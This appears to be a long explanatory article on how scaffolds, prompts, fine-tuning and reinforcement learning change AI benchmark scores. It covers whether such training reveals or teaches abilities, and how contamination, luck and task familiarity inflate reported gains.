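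The first agent was the base version of GPT-4 in a simple scaffold that could run commands and Python code. Its prompt included a short demonstration of how an agent should behave, and it completed 5% of the tasks. In the same scaffold, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. OpenAI's further training therefore added about 25 points, roughly as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

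METR then tried to improve on the June version without changing the model that took the actions. It switched to OpenAI's own format for calling tools and added tools for editing files, browsing the web and viewing images. It also had GPT-4 propose eight actions at every step and used a second copy, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, to pick the best one. Together, these changes raised the score from 30% to 38%.

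The last gain was not statistically significant. Each score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so if those errors are independent, the true gain could be from about zero to 16 points.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that OpenAI had already done much of the elicitation. Its training had taught the model to follow instructions, and better tools don't help an agent much until it can do that. But METR spent only a day or two on the prompt for the base model, so the 5% is probably too low and somewhat overstates OpenAI's contribution. METR also chose some groups of tasks partly because a GPT-4 agent could do a few of the tasks in them, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents.

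METR's own contribution might also have been larger with more access to GPT-4, which it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. It did not train the model on examples of people doing such tasks well. Developers may also work less on dangerous skills than on ordinary ones, which would leave more for others to elicit.

Later results are mixed. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) mentions that in earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the commercial scaffolds brought no major improvement over METR's own. But on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings. A tester can still get large gains from a well-trained model if the test setup is limiting its performance.

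### Why published gains tend to be too high

A gain is the difference between two scores, so researchers can inflate it by underestimating the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, some of which reported improvements even with random rewards. Most of the papers reported starting scores well below the models' official scores or those from standardised tests. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model had when tested properly.

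Simple changes to the test setup were enough to raise the starting models' scores. The LessWrong version of their analysis lists the correct answer format, better answer extraction, the recommended temperature and a few solved examples. A paper that leaves these out of the first measurement can credit its training method with gains that a competent test setup would have produced.

Davidson and colleagues warn that the inventors of a method may prefer to report benchmarks on which it does especially well, and are more likely to compare it with larger models when the comparison makes it look good. The survey by Davidson and colleagues drew on such papers, so its figures are probably closer to the methods' best results than to their typical ones.

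The third cause is luck, and it affects even careful researchers. Suppose someone writes 16 prompts that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 60%, and tries each on 100 questions. The standard error of one score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points

The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard errors above the mean, a value given by Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. The best prompt will therefore appear to score about

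60 + 1.77 × 4.9 ≈ 69%

The researcher sees an improvement of almost 9 points where there is none. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

The calculation assumes that the 16 errors are independent, but researchers normally try every prompt on the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy, all the scores rise together and no prompt gains an advantage. With a correlation of ρ between the errors, the expected overstatement becomes

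1.77 × 4.9 × √(1 − ρ)

For ρ = 0.75, the overstatement is 4.3 points instead of 8.7. Using more questions also reduces it, but halving it takes four times as many questions.

A separate test set removes the bias, because the winning prompt averages 60% on new questions. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that researchers need a separate test set even though choosing a prompt does not train the model on the answers.

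Hu and Tang measured the effect in GEPA, the prompt optimizer. They had it choose prompts using only 16 validation questions, then scored the chosen prompts on 600 other questions. For sorting questions by type, the gain was 38.8 points on the validation questions but 19.2 on the other 600. For the bank queries with 77 categories, the gain fell from 18.8 points to about 1.2. With 256 validation questions, the two measurements differed by at most 3 points. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so this problem does not affect them.

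Checking a gain accurately takes a fair number of fresh questions. Hu and Tang used 64 to check models that had repeatedly rewritten their own instructions. This removed the average bias, but a single estimate was typically still off by about 6 points.

The overstatement is smaller in more ordinary conditions. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. On average, the best prompt's score on the questions used to pick it was 1 to 3 points above their reference value. But that reference gives nearly equal weight to every prompt on the shortlist, so part of the gap may exist because the best prompt really is better. They also repeatedly picked a winner on one part of the questions and scored it on the rest. Those scores were only 0.7 to 0.9 points below the best prompt's score, and this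 smaller gap is probably closer to the effect of luck alone.

The same thing happens on public leaderboards, where the top entry is the best of many models and scaffolds. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks and re-ranked the entries, and estimate that luck inflates the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where the two leaders both scored 79.2%, the estimate is 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, 7 of them by less than that. Keeping the questions secret does not reduce this error, because it comes from having a limited number of tasks.

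### What ranges does the evidence support?

The size of a gain depends at least as much on the starting point as on the method:

| Method | Starting point | Gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's training to follow instructions and act as an agent | Base model | About 25 points on agent tasks | METR |
| Training to reason at length, with time to do so | Chat model | About 10 times the training computation on science and mathematics, with a range of 1 to 100 | Epoch AI |
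| Asking for written reasoning | Chat model | 4 to 6 points on exam questions | Preet and colleagues; Aali and colleagues |
| Asking for written reasoning | Reasoning model | 0 to 2 points on exam questions | Preet and colleagues; Aali and colleagues |
| Automated prompt search | Prompt that already asks for reasoning | Close to zero on exam questions | Aali and colleagues |
| Automated prompt search | Prompt that lacks useful advice | Up to 20 points on searches through documents | Agrawal and colleagues |
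| Switching between general coding scaffolds | Capable model in a working scaffold | Usually 0 to 8 points | Vats and Golev; Liu and Han |
| Restoring the model's memory of its own reasoning | Capable model in an unsuitable scaffold | 25 to 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI; ARC Prize |
| Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of one task | Small open model | About 45 points at the median, but only 5 on some tasks | Je and Raffel |

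These are averages or single results for particular models, and the gain on a new test could fall outside these ranges. A gain needs to be discounted further if it was measured on the same questions used to choose the setup. Subtracting a point or so may be enough with hundreds of questions, but with 16 questions most of the gain can be luck.

A tester also can't add the gains in different rows together, because some methods provide the same benefit. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined methods generally bring less than their separate gains would suggest, but they found too few studies that measured both the separate and combined gains.

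## Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach a new one?

Llama 3.1 8B's large gains from fine-tuning don't show whether the model could already do the tasks or learned them from the examples. The difference matters for safety because it affects how easily someone could get the same result. A person with a few examples and little money may be able to bring out a dangerous ability the model already has, but would need enough data and computation to teach it one it lacks.

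A model's elicited capability is its best score over an allowed class of setups. This definition can't distinguish revealing an ability from teaching one if the class includes unlimited training, because even a network with random weights would then count as capable of whatever a full training run could teach it. Researchers therefore limit the number of training examples, trainable weights or attempts, and measure how much of the gain remains. They also check whether the gain extends to tasks unlike the training examples.

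### How much information does the model need?

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure in bits how much a model takes in from its training data that also helps on new examples. They record the loss on each of n examples just before the model trains on it, and compare the total with the loss of the finished model:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

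EDL stands for excess description length, ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose two models train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, for a loss of 1 bit per question. Both end at 0.1 bits, which means they give the right answer a probability of about 93%. One model reaches that loss after ten examples, so its EDL is about 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. The other improves steadily over the whole set, so its EDL is about 1,000 × 0.45 = 450 bits. The first model probably had the ability already, even though both models' scores rose by the same amount.

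Memorised answers don't count towards EDL, because they don't reduce the loss on new examples. If the training labels are random, the expected EDL is zero however long the training lasts.

One example can be enough to bring out an ability if the model only lacks a clear idea of the task. A correct reply to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single solved example may show which one the tester wants. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports this effect in real models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. In many cases, a few bits of information from one example were enough to achieve a large part of a model's best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

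The bank queries with 77 categories are a hard case for this test because much of what Llama had to learn was where this bank draws the line between its categories. The model could probably already tell a lost card from a declined payment. Its large improvement with thousands of examples looks like teaching, but a high EDL can mean that the model learned a set of conventions.

Answer formats cause a similar problem. A model that has to write "The answer is X" first learns that layout, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the answer's tokens. The measure also depends on the training procedure, including the learning rate, so researchers can compare two models only if they train both the same way.

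### How few weights have to change?

A small change to a model's weights can add only a little information, so if it produces most of the gain from fine-tuning, the model presumably already had the rest of what it needed. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands can close 95% of it, which is still a tiny fraction of the billions of weights in these models. Choosing the weights more carefully, rather than at random, might produce the same gains with even fewer.

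Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + U × Σ × (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u) × Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from decomposing W, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v, and many matrices can share the same v, so training a few numbers can change the whole model.

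After reinforcement learning on 13 such numbers (26 bytes), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on GSM8K. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. Average scores over six mathematics tests are more informative. The model averaged 40.3% without training, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and 55.2% with all 7.6 billion weights trained, so training 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the gain from training all the weights. But the untrained and fully trained scores come from another study, and if the starting score is too low, this gain is also inflated.

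The training method makes a large difference. When Morris and colleagues trained only 13 numbers, the model scored 91% on GSM8K with reinforcement learning and 83% with supervised fine-tuning. With 120 numbers, it scored 95% and 84%. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning makes the model store every detail of the example solutions, including irrelevant wording, while a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit of information per attempt. A tester who tried only supervised fine-tuning could therefore conclude that the model had to learn something it could already do.

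Even when training a few parameters is enough to raise a score, it may be bringing out something other than general skill. Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models to reach any given score on GSM8K, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training.

Some behaviours are also easy for any model to learn. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) deals with this by adding control models of similar size that should not have the behaviour. It trains a random fraction p of each model's weights and computes

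recovered share = score with a fraction p trained / score with all weights trained

The target model is suspect if it recovers a larger share than the controls. This comparison makes the test much more convincing, but it may be hard to find a control that differs from the target only in lacking the behaviour in question.

### Does the base model ever succeed?

Researchers can also leave the weights alone and let the base model try many times. If it sometimes solves a problem, training may only have made it succeed more often. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

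pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 2% of samples will solve it at least once in 100 samples with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. In practice, researchers don't know p. They draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that a random selection of k samples includes a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They then average the result over all problems.

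Training can raise a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) while lowering its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100). Suppose a base model solves problem A in 40% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 21% to 45%, but its average pass@100 falls from about 93% to 50%.

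Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They tested each model before and after reinforcement learning, using the same prompts with no solved examples. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

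They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but doesn't give them new ways of reasoning. Distillation, where a model trains on a stronger model's outputs, gave a different result. A Qwen model trained on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every k. So the test can detect newly taught abilities, at least when the training data contains reasoning the model wouldn't have produced itself.

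Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, saw the same catching up with a newer model, Qwen3-4B. They used 120 problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

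Lucky guesses could explain some of the base model's successes after many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniform random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had given at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and to five of six on the AIME, excluding one unclear case. The samples are small, but the curves also crossed in programming, where a random guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

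The choice of k is a bigger problem. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with an astronomical number of attempts it would solve everything. Allowing unlimited attempts therefore makes the idea of an ability meaningless, as allowing unlimited training does. But a limited number of attempts can miss something the model can do, since a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues accept that no finite k can identify everything a model is able to write.

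### What does reinforcement learning change?

Some of the gains from reinforcement learning come from the first words of the answer. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin every answer with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. The opening contains no mathematics and no instruction to reason, so it must have brought out an ability the base model already had. Length alone doesn't explain the gain, since some other openings led to answers that were twice as long but scored below the plain base model's.

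The researchers traced the effect to a late stage of Olmo's original training, in which 83% of the artificially generated reasoning examples began with "Okay". They repeated part of this stage with "chicken" in place of "okay" throughout the data. When its answers started with "Chicken", the resulting model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, close to the 38.3% it scored with "Okay". Training on the unedited data had given only 2.4% with "Chicken". Without the edit, a model made to begin with "Chicken" responded to one algebra problem by inventing a question about chicken nuggets.

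This also shows that whether training reveals an ability or teaches a new one depends on which version of the model is the starting point. Reinforcement learning mostly revealed reasoning that Olmo's finished base model already had, but some of that reasoning may well have been new compared with earlier versions of the model.

On harder problems, the opening word of an answer accounts for less of the gain from reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that starting with "Alright" raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of that gain. They then generated answers with the base model, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top-ranked next tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

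Simple rules could not reproduce these choices. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write it at predetermined kinds of places lowered accuracy to 4.5%. The base model could already produce all the necessary words but was much worse at choosing when to use them. Whether better timing counts as a new ability is partly a question of definition.

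Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, divides the gain from reinforcement learning into

change in pass@1 = finishing + reliability + reach

Finishing means giving an answer before the token budget runs out. Reliability means getting a larger share of finished attempts right. Reach covers the problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the problems where the trained model did the same.

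Yang compared 20 published models with the models they were trained from on physics and mathematics problems. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from finishing more answers within the limit. Giving the starting models more tokens often had the same effect as training. On one group of problems where the trained models had done better at 4,000 tokens, the starting models rose from 44% to 80% when given 64,000 tokens, above the 68% the trained models had scored at 4,000. When the starting model already had enough tokens, most of the gain came from more reliably solving problems it could already solve some of the time. Solving problems that had been out of its reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets.

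Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had seemed to solve, and the result held for just 3.5% of them after more attempts or a closer reading.

All 20 models started from versions that already reasoned at length, so the study can't show what reinforcement learning adds to a model that hasn't been trained to reason. The study also defines reach narrowly. If a model goes from solving a problem once in eight attempts to solving it every time, the whole improvement counts as reliability, even though it is close to a new ability for a user who can't check the answers.

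### Can reinforcement learning build new abilities?

One objection to Yue and colleagues is that they stopped training too early to show whether much more training would take a model beyond what its base model can do. Liu and colleagues (2025) report that a model trained with their longer method, ProRL, solved some problems that its base model had failed even after many attempts.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds some support for both sides. The researchers looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and on average nearly a quarter of its attempts succeeded. But when the researchers continued a training run for 2,000 steps after it seemed to have levelled off, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even with a lenient scoring rule that reduced the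 effect of formatting.

The most direct evidence that fine-tuning can teach a new ability comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. The model had to shorten a string of letters to a single letter by applying fixed rules, using at most 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time exceeded this limit.

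On the two hardest of five levels, the starting model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned to combine steps. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model could go straight from "bae" to "a". Its earlier training contained no such shortcuts.

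Training only on the model's own successful attempts improved results faster at first, but the gains then levelled off. A successful attempt can contain invalid steps, and this method trains the model to copy them along with the good ones. Reinforcement learning also compares successes with failures on the same problem, which discourages steps that are common in failures.

The researchers then ran a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B, a normal pretrained model, on simplifying logic circuits. They first taught it to remove one gate at a time, using made-up names for the gates. It solved 39 of 40 problems that could be finished this way within the token limit, but rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. Every correct solution used a valid shortcut.

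These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can assemble a new procedure from steps the model can already carry out. The token limit makes the change look larger, though, because the starting model might have solved many of the same problems slowly if it had been allowed more tokens. In the artificial language, shortcuts emerged reliably only if the model had seen many shortening steps in a row during earlier training. Seeing about as many scattered through the data helped much less.

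Other researchers have looked for new abilities inside the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no detectable link to reasoning early in reinforcement learning but a clear one by the end. The paper takes them as evidence that training built new reasoning behaviour. But such features could also reflect a new habit, such as checking answers more often, so they are weaker evidence of a new ability than a trained model solving problems that the starting model couldn't.

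### Does the gain reach unfamiliar tasks?

If training improves a model only on problems like the training examples, it has probably taught something narrow. Broad improvement is harder to interpret, because both a newly taught general skill and a revealed one would help on many tasks. For example, the "Okay" opening improved Olmo's mathematics and programming without teaching the model anything. Broad improvement is good evidence that training taught a new skill only if the original model still fails after many attempts.

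The circuit experiment partly meets both conditions. The trained Qwen model correctly used one kind of shortcut that its training had never shown or required on seven of the nine circuits where the researchers tested it, though that shortcut was closely related to ones the model had practised.

Results on combining skills are mixed. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but usually failed problems that required two of these skills together. Their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a different strategy from the one they had practised. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports more success with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models improved on larger sets of numbers and on forms of solution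 that had not appeared in training.

These studies may disagree because only some of them include combined problems in training. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made of two linked parts and tested them on problems with three. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training on the skills separately may not be enough for the combined tasks.

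Earlier training also seems to matter here. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model solve problems with three to five parts if supervised fine-tuning had already included two-part examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had all the separate skills. This conflicts with experiments by Yuan and colleagues (2025), in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it already had. Their experiments started from a large pretrained model, which may have already seen enough combined problems.

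### Why can random rewards raise scores?

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that Shao and colleagues (2025) raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points using random rewards, compared with 29.1 points using correct ones. Random rewards don't depend on which answers are right, so they can't teach a model to solve problems. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the same training, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

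Researchers have proposed three explanations. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Random rewards favour no answer on average, but clipping can shift the updates towards what the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, which works well on these problems, so doing this more often raises its score.

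Another explanation is that the test questions were in the model's training data (contamination). When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained Qwen on newly generated calculation problems. Accuracy rose steadily with correct rewards, stayed flat or made small, unstable gains with random rewards, and collapsed with inverted rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the internal workings of the Qwen models and argues that uninformative rewards shift them towards retrieving stored answers.

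The third explanation is that strong models benefit from random rewards whatever their family. Its supporters argue that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains, and they report gains on models other than Qwen. Part of the effect may come from the starting scores. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that changing only the format of the prompt can move Qwen-Math's score substantially.

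*Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The evidence of contamination is strong for Qwen on MATH-500, but contamination can't explain gains on problems that were not in a model's training data.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using random rewards to test what a model can already do. In its experiments, two starting models changed by different amounts even when trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards, so the effect depends on the starting model. Since random rewards contain no information about correctness, a gain from them is good evidence that training revealed something the model already had. That could still be a memorised answer, so the test needs problems written after the model's training data ended. On such problems, the extra gain from correct rewards over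 random ones would show how much the feedback contributed.

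## When does a higher score show only practice at the test?

Training can raise a score by bringing out an ability or by teaching a new one. It can also raise a score by giving the model practice on the test's own questions or very similar ones. The model may then be no better at anything except the test.

### Leaked questions, similar practice and skill

Contamination means that the test's own questions were in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested base models by giving them a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out the next four problems of HumanEval, a programming test, though none of them were in its input. They were in order and word for word, including a spelling mistake in the original. The model reproduced 96% of HumanEval's problems together with their official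 solutions, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

A model gains task familiarity by training on tasks similar to those in a test, without seeing the test questions. Developers can produce this familiarity deliberately. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), for example, describes how to score training documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keep only the top tenth of the text.

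A model that has learned the skill a test measures can also use it on new questions. The school mathematics test GSM8K has circulated so widely that many models have probably seen its problems. But when *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models new versions with different numbers, names and wording, their average accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 94.9% on the originals. These models may have memorised some of the original answers, but they could also do the mathematics.

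Two checks help to separate these causes:

| Reason for a higher score | Score on new questions of the same kind | Lead over other models once all get the same training |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Falls | May remain |
| Task familiarity | Holds up | Mostly disappears |
| Skill that carries over | Holds up | Shrinks if the training teaches the other models the same skill |

### Did newer models make better use of computation?

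In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied familiarity with the test task in 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before November 2023 with later ones. Around that time, developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as including instructions and answers in the first training run, or choosing its data based on benchmark results.

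To compare the two groups at equal training computation, they fitted the formula

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

C is the training computation, r is the score from guessing, c is the point at which scores begin to rise, and α is how steeply they rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead, which was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. The newer models seemed to gain much more from the same computation.

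The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, so the difference between the groups shrank to about half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero.

They also created such a lead on purpose by fine-tuning a copy of each older model and leaving the original unchanged. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When the researchers then trained both groups further, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

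Another experiment changed only the layout of the questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, testers usually measure the probability the model assigns to each answer option as a continuation of the question, without showing it the list of options. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. When the questions included a list of options to choose from, as on MMLU, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points, respectively. Removing the list of options from MMLU made their lead there disappear.

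The newer models' lead depends so much on the layout that memorised questions are unlikely to explain it. These models had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions, and did not necessarily know more.

The evidence from GSM8K is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems may well have taught the older models some mathematics that the newer ones had learned earlier. In that case the newer models' lead reflected a real skill, but it took little extra training to add that skill to an older model.

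Equal training also shifted the apparent sudden jumps in ability to lower levels of computation. On MMLU, the older models scored at about the level of guessing until their training computation reached roughly 1.3 × 10²² operations, then improved quickly. After the models were fine-tuned on 64,000 examples, their scores began to climb at about 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, 23 times less computation. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computation then explained 95% of the variation between models, up from 63%.

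So the jump on MMLU came largely from models learning how to answer this kind of question, while their knowledge grew more gradually. Snell and colleagues used the same shift to forecast when few-shot prompting would start to work. The MMLU jump remained when Dominguez-Olmedo's team used a score that gives credit for the probability assigned to each answer, although other researchers had attributed such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring.

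In a longer version of the paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that giving all the models the same training moved a model by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking of 56, and by 21 at most. The Pythia models, which were trained on data with little resemblance to the tests, had all scored no better than guessing on either test. After fine-tuning, they followed almost the same trend as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Their original scores had therefore shown almost nothing about how they compared with each other.

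The 56 models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size for current ones. The researchers found similar results with 36 chat and instruction-following models, and on five harder benchmarks.

### Training every model before testing it

If developers can't avoid giving their models some practice, evaluators can give every model the same amount. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 24 benchmarks and 61 open models of up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 of that benchmark's training examples. They tried three learning rates, kept the version that did best on a validation set, and scored it on the test questions.

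They then checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Without the extra training, τ averaged 0.52, which means that two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order roughly 76% of the time. With the training, τ averaged 0.76, which raises that figure to about 88%. τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics tests, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

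Epoch AI describes the agreement between ordinary benchmark scores as already high, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. Spearman's correlation is usually higher than Kendall's τ, though. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, 0.73 corresponds to a τ of about 0.54, close to what Zhang and colleagues found before fine-tuning. The two groups therefore seem to have measured similar levels of agreement, though they described them differently.

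More agreement doesn't prove the new rankings are more accurate, because heavy fine-tuning could erase real differences in skill along with differences in practice, leaving the models ranked mostly by size and training computation. Zhang's team has some evidence that the rankings reflect more than the fine-tuning itself. They measured how well the base models, before fine-tuning, predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. This predicted the models' ranking after fine-tuning quite well, with an average τ of 0.78. It worked much less well for instruction-tuned models, at 0.51.

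### One labelled example and a majority vote

Many benchmarks have no suitable training set. AIME, the mathematics competition, has no official one, and the one for MMLU consists largely of reading comprehension, although the test is about academic knowledge. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, therefore let each model practise on the test questions themselves, without showing it the answers:

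1. They pick one example with a known answer and train the model on it with reinforcement learning, which mainly teaches it the expected format.
2. For each test question, the model writes 32 answers, and a program takes the most common one as the provisional correct answer.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the answers that match it.
4. After 300 such training steps in the main experiments, they score the model against the real answer key.

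Suppose 20 of the 32 answers to a question are "12". The program rewards only those 20, even if the true answer is 15. This makes the model more consistent, so it tends to help on questions where the model's most common answer is already right. The model is given the correct answer to only one example, so a large gain is good evidence that it already had most of what it needed.

The main test used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, and versions of it that various teams had fine-tuned to reason better. In published scores, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After all the models went through the procedure, the lead almost vanished, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions. Wang and Heckel found similar results with the 1.5-billion-parameter version and across four sets of problems: MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025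 and OlympiadBench.

The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on the outputs of a much stronger model. It kept a consistent lead, which fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that distillation can add reasoning the base model wouldn't have produced itself. The test's 3,072-token limit on answers may have reduced that lead, since distilled models tend to reason at length.

Part of the 27-point lead may be due to differences in test setup. The scores before the procedure came from earlier papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later ones with their own prompt and token limit. For example, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had a published score of 0.6% on MATH-500, compared with 50.0% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. After the procedure, the base model scored 40.5% and the trained version's score fell to 46.3%. The base model's 0.6% suggests that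 the original setup hardly measured its mathematical ability.

The models may simply have adapted to the particular test questions. To check this, Wang and Heckel trained small Qwen and Llama models on 250 of the MATH-500 questions and tested them on the other 250. Scores were only slightly lower on the held-out half, which is good evidence against overfitting to particular questions. It doesn't rule out contamination, because a model that had memorised MATH-500 during its original training would do well on both halves. There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data included many of these problems, so some of the answers the procedure brought out may have been memorised.

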